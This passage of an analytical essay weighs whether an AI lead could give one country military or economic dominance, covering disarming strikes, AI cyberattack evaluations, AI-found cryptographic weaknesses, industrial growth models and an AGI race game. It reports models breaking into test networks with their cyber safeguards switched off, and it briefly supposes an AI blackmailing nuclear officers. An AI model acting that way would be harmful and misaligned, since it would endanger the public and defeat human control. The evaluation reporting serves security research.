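The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science rule out a reliable disarming strike, because no computer could solve the sensor fusion problems involved. Sensor fusion means combining readings from many sensors into one picture. Sonar, radar and satellites each produce a set of contacts, and a computer has to work out which contacts are the same object. With 10 objects and three sensors, there are about 13 trillion ways to match them. With 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶. Good algorithms don't try every combination, but with three or more sensors nobody knows a method that is both fast and exact in every case. The defender can add decoys to make the problem larger, and Geist thinks the problem may be intractable even for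 quantum computers.

Limits of this kind rest partly on unproved beliefs about which problems are hard, and AI has already overturned one of those beliefs. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no algorithm could solve certain logic problems in much less than exponential time. Computer scientists had derived many other limits from the hypothesis, and these lost their support. The refutation did not make any problem easier to solve in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input that fits in the memory of any computer.

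A more practical weakness is that results about computationally hard problems usually concern exact answers to the worst cases. An attacker might face an ordinary case, and better sensors would clear up many ambiguities before a computer had to deal with them. Finding six missile submarines is not a large combinatorial problem unless the defender also deploys convincing decoys. Approximate answers are less useful here than in most fields, however, because a single overlooked submarine could destroy dozens of cities. Geist's argument is therefore much more persuasive when the defender has prepared than when it relies on the forces it has today.

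### Capabilities that nobody can specify

Fearon complains that debates about superintelligence resemble Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If debaters can assume that AI has any power physics allows, no defence is ever good enough and there is nothing left to discuss. So he asks what even a superintelligence could not do. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control nuclear weapons, but adds that in that case nuclear war might not be among the five worst problems.

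Some of the limits Weisiger describes would bind any intelligence. Nobody can predict a coin toss in a sealed room without information about the coin. But randomness protects only against prediction, and a drone can still see and follow a launcher that moves at random. An air gap is weaker still, because it depends on people following the rules. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection. A disarming strike needs reliability most, and Weisiger may be right that AGI would have no reliable way around air gaps, but this is not a fundamental limit like the one on predicting the coin toss.

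Fearon's point about testing also has exceptions. Nobody can rehearse the whole strike, but a navy that thinks it can track every enemy submarine can spend months checking whether the submarines return to port when and where it predicted. Repeated success would give a government evidence that it can do what is probably the hardest part of the plan.

Fearon also treats the disarming strike and the perfect defence as separate projects, although a leader could combine them. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads, a first strike destroys 99% of them, and missile defences stop 99% of the rest. Either measure alone would have a 5% chance of preventing all retaliation, but together they would have a 97% chance. If each measure is only 95% effective, the combined chance falls to 47%. The calculation assumes that warheads survive or fail independently, which favours the attacker too much, because one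 surviving submarine could launch many at once. Even so, the combination is the best argument that dominance doesn't require perfection, and Fearon doesn't really answer it. He would probably reply that a government would still be risking its cities on figures that nobody had tested in war. He doubts that many leaders would see enough to gain from a planned first strike, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

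In a hard takeoff, the defender's options depend on how quickly it can carry them out. With only an order, bombers can disperse, submarines can put to sea, and commanders can start choosing routes at random. Printed codes and simple decoys might take months. New ways of delivering warheads take much longer. Russia, worried about American missile defences, unveiled its Poseidon nuclear torpedo in 2018, 16 years after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A rival with a year's warning would have only the quicker responses and whatever it had already built. The leader would also have to move quickly. It would need to fill oceans with sensors or build millions of drones in the same year, and either would be hard to do in secret.

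### Sudden jumps in cyberattack

Mitre and Predd call a decisive capability that appears suddenly a wonder weapon. It is most likely to emerge in cyberattack, because software needs no factory. AI systems improved at cyberattack very abruptly in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tests them on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt.

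Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the April network, and its designers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find their own. The network had also passed a security design review, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says it also helped the models that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave them a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power.

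Tests on real systems give a less one-sided result. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 offensive security challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but left most unsolved. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. One way to reach that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.

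A government's networks could therefore become much easier to break into from one model to the next. This would not necessarily leave its nuclear forces open to attack. Zero Energy imitates a corporate network, while a government can isolate its nuclear command systems, have people watch them around the clock, and keep backups that work in a different way. After getting in, the attacker would also have to disable every weapon, or every channel that could carry a launch order, and keep them disabled until a physical attack had destroyed them. The institute's tests measured none of this. Weisiger thinks cyberattack is where AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin, but notes that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even though Russia has had strong reasons to try in Ukraine.

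Defenders can use AI to find flaws too. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless expects AI to favour attackers, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Between September and late November, the NCSC saw a marked rise in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, organisations that neglect basic security seem to be most at risk.

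### Codes and ciphers

Armed forces use cryptography to protect much of their information and communications, and AI has begun to find weaknesses in it too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November, an internal Claude model found a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

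The attack doesn't break the lattice cryptography standards. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured block of the problem, but the standards fix the block size at 256 and gain security by adding more blocks. The panel expects the attack to improve and recommends that organisations continue moving to the new standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) agrees that lattice-based cryptography remains unbroken, and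 *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sees no real-world risk to today's security. The US standards agency NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group warns that delaying the move to post-quantum encryption would prolong reliance on older encryption, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the US National Security Agency in calling for a fast move.

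A state that secretly broke a rival's everyday encryption might learn a lot about where the rival's forces were, which would help with the first of Aschenbrenner's routes. But it still might not be able to forge or block a launch order. The rival could encrypt its orders using Fearon's printed tables of random codes. If a key is truly random, at least as long as the message, secret, and used only once, no software, however intelligent, can recover the message without it, although a spy could photograph the tables.

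### From invention to fielded weapons

Most weapons have to be built, and the armed forces have to learn to use them. Fearon gives the example of an AGI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Someone has to set up factories and production lines, and then officers have to work the swarms into their plans, with thousands of small decisions at each stage. The people who make those decisions have conflicting interests and know things that others don't, and an AGI can't solve these problems by calculation alone. He suspects that the most important military effect of AGI may be the advantage gained by whichever country uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient.

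These delays considerably weaken the Gulf War argument. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, with six spent on research and design and four on production, testing and training. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the weapon is ready in 4.6 years, about 2.2 times as fast as before. At that rate, a seven-month lead is worth about 15 months of ordinary military progress. Aschenbrenner describes a century of progress in a decade, which would require factories and training grounds to speed up as much as laboratories. He expects robots to make that possible, so his military case depends heavily on how fast AI can transform industry.

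The opponent also keeps learning. Weisiger describes how each side in Ukraine answered the other's drones with jammers and plain netting. A system that gives one army a clear advantage becomes the other army's main target, and few systems survive for long between well-armed opponents. An army built around AGI would need a constant supply of replacements, so the speed of its factories would limit it even after the designs were finished.

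### Coercion short of nuclear war

Nuclear weapons protect a country best when its survival is at stake. Threats to use them over smaller matters, such as an island or a trade dispute, are harder to believe because carrying them out could mean national suicide. A leader with better conventional forces could exploit this. Fearon accepts that the first states to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize or hold marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If China got better AI-guided targeting first, it might be able to disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also considers a case where only one side has the cyber capability to find every intruder in its own systems and shut down the enemy's communications and surveillance. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, but thinks it could greatly strengthen conventional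 operations for a while.

Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender if both sides had it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would make them easier to hit. The threat of cyberattack might also discourage both sides from starting a war, because commanders who can't be sure that their own systems haven't been compromised have less reason to trust a complicated plan. Weisiger adds that brilliant planning can't take the risk out of war. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception, and if the French and British had seen through it sooner, they might have encircled the German army. Even the best plan an AGI could find might still fail.

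The leader might be able to coerce a rival through cyberattacks, without taking territory. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. If a state could repeatedly cut off a rival's electricity or payments, the rival could hardly answer with nuclear weapons, but doing nothing would invite further demands. Its best reply might be to cause similar damage, which would be difficult if it were far behind in AI. Such attacks seem a more plausible use of a several-month lead than a disarming strike, because they can begin with software alone and the leader can stop if they go wrong.

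Such pressure may achieve only limited aims. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but has not been able to make it give up its weapons programme. In Afghanistan and Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, the United States won on the battlefield but could not impose the kind of government it wanted. Weisiger thinks AGI could make occupation harder, since people who suspect that every conciliatory message is machine-made propaganda may resist more stubbornly. A leader in AI might therefore win a series of disputes over borders, shipping or trade and still have no safe way to remove a nuclear-armed government that refused to give in.

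## Could the leader outgrow the rest of the world economically?

A country could dominate the world without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than everyone else's for long enough. A country that made nine-tenths of the world's goods could outbuild any alliance and buy the cooperation of most governments, although, as Fearon stresses, this would not remove a rival's nuclear deterrent. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats outgrowing other countries as a separate route to a decisive strategic advantage, which a country could take without breaking any international norms.

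Suppose a country starts with 25% of world output, about the American share, while the rest of the world grows at 3% a year. How long it takes to pull away depends on its own growth:

| Leader's growth | Years to reach 50% of world output | Years to reach 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% a year | 17 | 50 |
| 30% a year | 5 | 14 |
| 100% a year (yearly doubling) | 1.7 | 5 |

China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1980, which is among the fastest sustained growth on record. The two faster rows would require growth without precedent, and they assume that the rest of the world stays at 3% for the whole period.

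### Software, chips and factories

AI could speed up growth through three feedback loops. The software loop is the fastest because it needs no new chips, and one turn might take weeks. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, but a factory needs months to make each new design. In the industrial loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, power stations and robots, and one turn probably takes a year or more. The slower loops can go further because they aren't limited to the chips that already exist. Industry can expand until energy, materials or space run out.

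A hard takeoff in software could therefore be over before the first new chip factory opened, leaving the leader with superintelligence but an economy little changed from the year before.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to speed up research in general, and then industry. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. This has little effect at first, while AI's contribution is small. If AI does 1% of the world's research and its contribution grows tenfold a year, total research effort rises by 9% in the first year and 83% in the second, then more than quintuples in the third. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress would probably fit into less than a decade. If the century after 1925 had gone ten times as fast, astronauts would have walked on the Moon in 1929, and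 the first bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Mathematics and computer science would speed up far more than drug development, which has to wait for slow experiments.

### How fast could factories copy themselves?

New inventions add little to output until someone builds them, and today the supply of workers limits how much anyone can build. A company that doubled its machines without hiring anyone would leave many of them idle. If robots could do the work, a factory could build its own robots instead of hiring workers.

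Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelting, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. He replaces human labour with robots and chips, then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all these industries together could reproduce themselves.

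With the production methods of 2017, output could double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but to well under two years. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive changes the result little, because they are a small part of what the economy has to produce. Ignoring electricity and repairs, a $30,000 robot that replaced $30 of human labour an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked only 40 hours a week, it would take six months.

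Binder assumes that AI can do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing. He assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so his result doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. His growth rate is a maximum, for an economy that consists mostly of heavy industry and reinvests all its output. If people consumed half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for this. It makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and the machine tools for building robots are also scarce. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in the next two. If the leader in the example above needed four years for its first doubling and one year for each later one, it would reach 90% of world output after about eight years instead of five.

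In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build robots, and finally machines manufacture goods with atomic precision. They discuss whether output might eventually double every week, and whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. China seems the most likely candidate. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman points out that China has more spare electricity than the US and is adding capacity faster, while new American power plants wait a long time to connect to the grid.

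### Energy, minerals and land

Minerals probably wouldn't stop the expansion. Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining have little effect on growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas could last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. An economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double, so the leader would need about ten years to reach 90%.

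Land would eventually become scarce, but perhaps too late to matter for this contest. By a rough calculation, covering the whole United States with ordinary solar panels would supply about a hundred times as much energy as the country uses now. If the economy doubled every year for five years, it would be 32 times as large. If energy use grew as fast as the economy, the panels would have to cover almost a third of the country, which is physically possible but would provoke fierce political opposition. After two more doublings, the country would need more energy than panels on all its land could supply.

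A government could also refuse to allow the build-out. Binder thinks this would only move it elsewhere, since a country that permitted the robots would be vastly richer within a few years. He is probably right that some country would allow it. But refusals would still affect which country came out ahead, particularly if the leader in AI refused.

### Trade and copying

Forethought's argument that one country could outgrow the world relies on growth that accelerates as an economy gets larger. In its simplest version, an economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its output (an exponent of 2 in the growth equation). If one country starts with 60% of world output, its share reaches 90% when its output has grown 16-fold and everyone else's has grown less than threefold. If all economies grew exponentially at the same rate, its share would stay at 60%.

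Trade changes who counts as the bigger economy. If the United States stayed at 25% and tried to go it alone, the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before this dynamic works in its favour. The United States and its allies together already have that much. The United States might get there alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Eight times 25% would be 200%, so the comparison only works for American output relative to everyone else's, which would go from a third to 2.7 times.)

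No country makes everything it needs, however. The United States can't produce advanced chips without lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and to build its own it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade cutting output everywhere to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover from that in about 19 months, so a government intent on dominance might accept the loss, or avoid most of it by withdrawing from trade gradually. This assumes the economy could still double every year without imports, which would be difficult if the lack of one machine stopped its chip production.

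Some members of a bloc might also worry that their partners would outgrow them next. If 51 of 100 equal countries outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

Forethought is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. Chips, phones and robots are especially hard to protect because a buyer can take them apart.

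Copying puts a strict limit on what a temporary lead can achieve. Suppose the leader doubles its output every year, and the rest of the world starts doing the same after a delay. The leader's share rises during the delay and then stops:

| Delay before the rest of the world catches on | Leader's final share, starting from 25% |
| --- | --- |
| 7 months | 33% |
| 2 years | 56% |
| 5 years | 90% |

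Binder observes that when an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. That is a huge military advantage over a rival that started at the same size, but a country that began with a quarter of world output would be only slightly ahead of everyone else combined. A lead of about seven months, which the United States currently has over China in AI, would add eight percentage points to that country's share of world output. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader would have to extend its lead from months to years by denying others the chips, robots and models as well as the ideas.

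Forethought doubts that American companies would cooperate with such a policy. They would have abundant AI labour to sell, while most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are abroad. A superintelligent system could show German workers how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have, and Germany would then have robots that build more robots. Banning these sales would cost AI companies most of their foreign revenue, and Chinese competitors might take the business. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely happen through an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls.

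Unclaimed resources in space might make a moderate economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have a far larger economy than any country confined to this planet. The leader would gain a decisive advantage only if it could seize a much larger share of these resources than its share of world output, for example 90% of the resources with 60% of output. If countries got shares in proportion to their industry, expansion into space would preserve the existing balance.

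### The tasks that machines can't do

Most economists don't expect anything like this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Binder objects that such estimates essentially freeze AI at its 2023 abilities. They are forecasts of AI's abilities, and provide little guidance about an economy in which AI can do nearly everything.

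In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) examines whether an explosion in economic growth is already on its way. He defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year and shows that fast progress in computing produces one only if information can readily substitute for other things. Information can't replace food, for example. If such limits are widespread, growth depends increasingly on whatever improves slowest.

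He ran seven tests on American data. Five were negative, including tests for faster productivity growth, faster wage growth and faster falls in the price of equipment. Two were positive: information technology was becoming a larger part of the capital stock, and owners of capital were receiving a rising share of national income. In his simulations, growth crossed 20% a year around the time capital's share passed 80%. If the share kept rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100.

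Newer figures give much the same date. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2120. The two studies measure the share somewhat differently, but its rise had clearly not accelerated sharply by 2023. Tests like these can rule out an explosion in progress better than they can predict one. If AI took over most research and factory work within two years, the income statistics would show it only while it was happening.

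Jones and Tonetti explain why automation has transformed so many jobs without raising the growth rate. They treat the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to be done, so the scarcest task limits the total. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely good and free software would raise output by less than 1%. Automating all the work that people could do remotely, about a third of the economy, would raise output by a little under 20%. The result is very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, automating the same third would more than triple output.

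This formula appears to contradict Binder, who thinks that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The difference depends mostly on whether displaced workers move to the remaining task. Suppose people do all the work in an economy of 20 equally important tasks, and machines then take over 19 of them perfectly. With σ at 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if the workers on the last task get no help. If all the displaced workers join them, that task has 20 times as much labour and output rises 72-fold, so Binder's figure is cautious by comparison.

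If the rest of the world didn't grow, a 3.6-fold rise in the leader's output would take it from 25% to 55% of world output, and a 20-fold rise would take it to 87%. The actual rise would fall somewhere in between, because workers can change occupations but need time to retrain. An unemployed programmer, for example, can't become an electrician in a month.

The last tasks left to humans may also matter less for power than for living standards. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten, comforting a patient with dementia and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring has much to do with making steel, drones or chips. A country's measured income might therefore grow slowly because childcare and nursing stayed expensive, while its physical output and the arsenal it could build doubled every year or two.

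Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Neither simulation includes a hard takeoff, because both use historical rates. The history is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti took what they call the "heroic" step of asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period.

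*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the need for people to do the remaining 1%, checking the AI, would prevent explosive growth. But if checking needs 1% of the workforce now, output could in principle grow 100-fold before checking occupied everyone. The number of people competent to check is probably a tighter limit, though a government that thought it was in a race might check less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds hardly any data on which tasks in AI research will stay hard to automate, or on how much they would slow progress.

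### Invention or adoption?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments worry too much about who invents a technology. He attributes economic leadership to spreading a general-purpose technology more widely than other countries do, whereas the usual account attributes it to dominating the newest industries, such as textiles and steam engines, and later electricity and chemicals. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that electricity has potential users in nearly every sector, so its effect on national power depends on how many of them adopt it. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) criticises assessments of China that focus on its ability to produce novel advances. He told The Wire China that the United States was better than China at diffusing key technologies.

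Several others have applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe it as a normal technology that will spread only as fast as organisations can change. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, objects to the idea of a single contest with one winner, since the United States and China are taking different paths. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to integrate AI into the economy and another to shape the technology the rest of the world uses.

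China's policy fits this view. Kyle Chan, in the Brookings discussion, calls the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They want AI in factories, schools, hospitals, drug research and government offices, as they earlier wanted computers and the internet. Chinese developers also give away models that are cheap to run. Edelman says some American companies privately admit to using them, despite misgivings, because they cost about 5% as much as American models. But emphasizing adoption doesn't guarantee success at it, and Ding's comparison of the two countries is a reason to doubt that China is ahead.

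Adoption was slow in earlier industrial revolutions largely because it needed engineers, mechanics and managers, who took decades to train. AGI could fill all three roles. Binder compares AGI to skilled immigrants, who can start work without anyone redesigning the workplace. He also notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. He calls a few years of diffusion a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

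That is a good answer to someone who doubts the industrial explosion will ever happen, but a poor one for a government worried about its rivals, because a few years would decide the contest. Suppose the leader reaches AGI seven months before a rival but needs three years to get its first large robot factories running, while the rival needs only two. The rival's industrial boom would start five months before the leader's. In that case, planning laws, grid connections and existing factories would matter more than when each side reached AGI.

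AI that automates its own adoption would also help other countries adopt it. A system that can install itself in an Ohio factory can do the same in Hanoi, and it can help a rival's engineers take apart an imported robot. Ding's view would therefore still apply after AGI, but with different bottlenecks. Training and management might no longer hold adoption back, but power, permits, factories and access to the best models would still determine who benefits. Some people also apply his argument more broadly than he does. A new cyberweapon, for example, can matter before anyone else has adopted it, and Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that his argument concerned long-run economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

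### Unequal growth between great powers

In 1958, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power-transition theory, according to which major war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the international order becomes about as strong as the country that leads it. A large gap in strength is relatively safe because the weaker side expects to lose. By this reasoning, a takeoff that put the United States far ahead of China might lower the risk of war once the takeoff was over, while one that helped China catch up would raise it.

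Fast growth would shorten the dangerous period when a challenger and the leader are roughly equal. Suppose that period lasts while the challenger's output is between 80% and 120% of the leader's. If the challenger grows at 5% a year and the leader at 2%, it takes 14 years to cross that range. If the challenger's output doubles every year while the leader's grows at 3%, it takes about seven months. The two governments would have less time to fight, but also hardly any time to negotiate new arrangements over territory, trade or alliances.

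*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that power transition theory is well suited to analyzing AI because it traces power to population, economic productivity and political capacity, all of which AI may change. The theory has long implied that very large countries become the strongest once they are productive enough. But if machines do the work and much of the fighting, as Binder expects, a small state with an automated industrial base could outproduce and outgun a far more populous one.

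### Countries without frontier AI

Most governments have no prospect of leading. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in large AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Middle powers such as the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to specialise in part of the supply chain, or to gain more from using AI than others gain from inventing it. Segal warns that if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, these countries may never catch up.

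Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) found in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that its companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. They think Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard European officials worry that Washington could cut off their companies' access to American models. Chinese open models would avoid that risk, since a company can run them on its own machines, but they raise other security concerns.

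Other countries would still own things the leader needs, including ASML's machines and most of the world's factories and minerals. How much they could earn from them depends on whether AI companies compete with each other. In Forethought's German example, competition among AI companies might leave most of the profit with the German manufacturers, while a single seller could charge monopoly prices and keep most of it. Over time, that seller might use the profits to buy the factories.

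## Is it rational to race if the takeoff would be fast?

A government that expected a hard takeoff, and believed even part of the case that the winner would gain military or economic dominance, would want to reach AGI before its rivals. Racing means going faster by accepting more danger, such as by moving staff and chips from safety research to capability research, or by testing new systems for less time. Building more power stations to stay ahead is not racing in this sense. Racing makes sense only if the better chance of coming first is worth the extra danger, and a fast takeoff probably increases both.

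### A prize and a shared catastrophe

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the problem to a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. They choose at the same time, neither knows the other's choice, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The model needs four numbers:

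- A is what a country gains by developing AGI first.
- B is what it gains by coming second and adopting the other country's AGI.
- c is the cost of the added risk of catastrophe, including loss of control, misuse and war. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when the other accelerates. It is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.

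With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, each country can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 if both hold back. A country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of coming first, so it can expect 7.6 − c, and the other can expect 4.4 − c. If both accelerate, their chances are even again and each can expect 6 − c. The table gives the results for a smaller and a larger catastrophe.

| Choices | c = 1 | c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
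| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 6.6 for the racer, 3.4 for the other | 5.6 for the racer, 2.4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 4 each |

When c is 1, accelerating pays whatever the other country does. Both accelerate and get 5, although they could both have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 2, a country that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back as well, but a country that expects a race still does better to join it (4 against 2.4). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, which game theorists call a coordination game. Racing is the better choice regardless of what the rival does when

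(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the gain from accelerating, which is the increase in the chance of coming first multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second. In the example, it is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

If a catastrophe would be only just bad enough to make restraint stable, restraint may still be unlikely. In this example, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 1.6/c. That threshold is 80% when c is 2, 40% when c is 4 and 10% when c is 16. Few governments would be 80% confident of a rival's restraint in a contest like this.

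If a fast takeoff left the follower no time to catch up, first place would be worth much more than second. Raising A to 20 increases the gain from accelerating to 3.6, so a catastrophe loss (c) of 2 would no longer make restraint stable. But a faster takeoff would probably also be harder to control. If c rose from 2 to 4.5, in proportion to the gain, the choice would be the same as before. A government therefore can't conclude that it should race just because it expects a fast takeoff.

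### How the date of AGI matters

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds. Each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, which could happen in any round. In the meantime both earn something from ordinary progress in AI. Let C be a country's earnings per round when both hold back, F its earnings when it alone accelerates, and h the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Mutual restraint is stable if

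h/(1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With c = 1, the part in square brackets is 0.6. Suppose restraint earns a country 0.1 more per round than accelerating would. If each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, the left side is about 0.07, which is below 0.1, so restraint holds. At 50%, the left side is 0.6 and restraint fails. The threshold is a one-in-seven chance of AGI per round. If a round lasts a year, restraint is stable only if the two countries expect AGI to take more than seven years on average, and anyone who believes the forecasts for 2027 expects a much shorter wait.

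But short timelines don't always favour racing. If c is 2 and accelerating earns a country 0.1 more per round, perhaps because its companies can sell new products sooner, restraint is stable only if the chance of AGI is *above* 20% a round. When AGI is further off, the extra profit outweighs the risk of catastrophe. A nearer date makes everyday profits matter less and the final outcome matter more, whether the prize or the danger is the larger part of that outcome.

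Countries can also respond to each other. Under a grim trigger strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good, so the first to accelerate has the advantage for only one round. In the example with c = 1, if everyday earnings are the same at either pace, this threat makes restraint stable as long as the chance of AGI per round is below 62.5%, whereas restraint would never be stable without it.

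A round then lasts as long as a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. In a slow takeoff, the response would probably come long before AGI did. In a hard takeoff, a secret sprint might succeed before anyone noticed, and the threat of retaliation would deter nobody. This is one reason proposals for agreements depend so heavily on verification.

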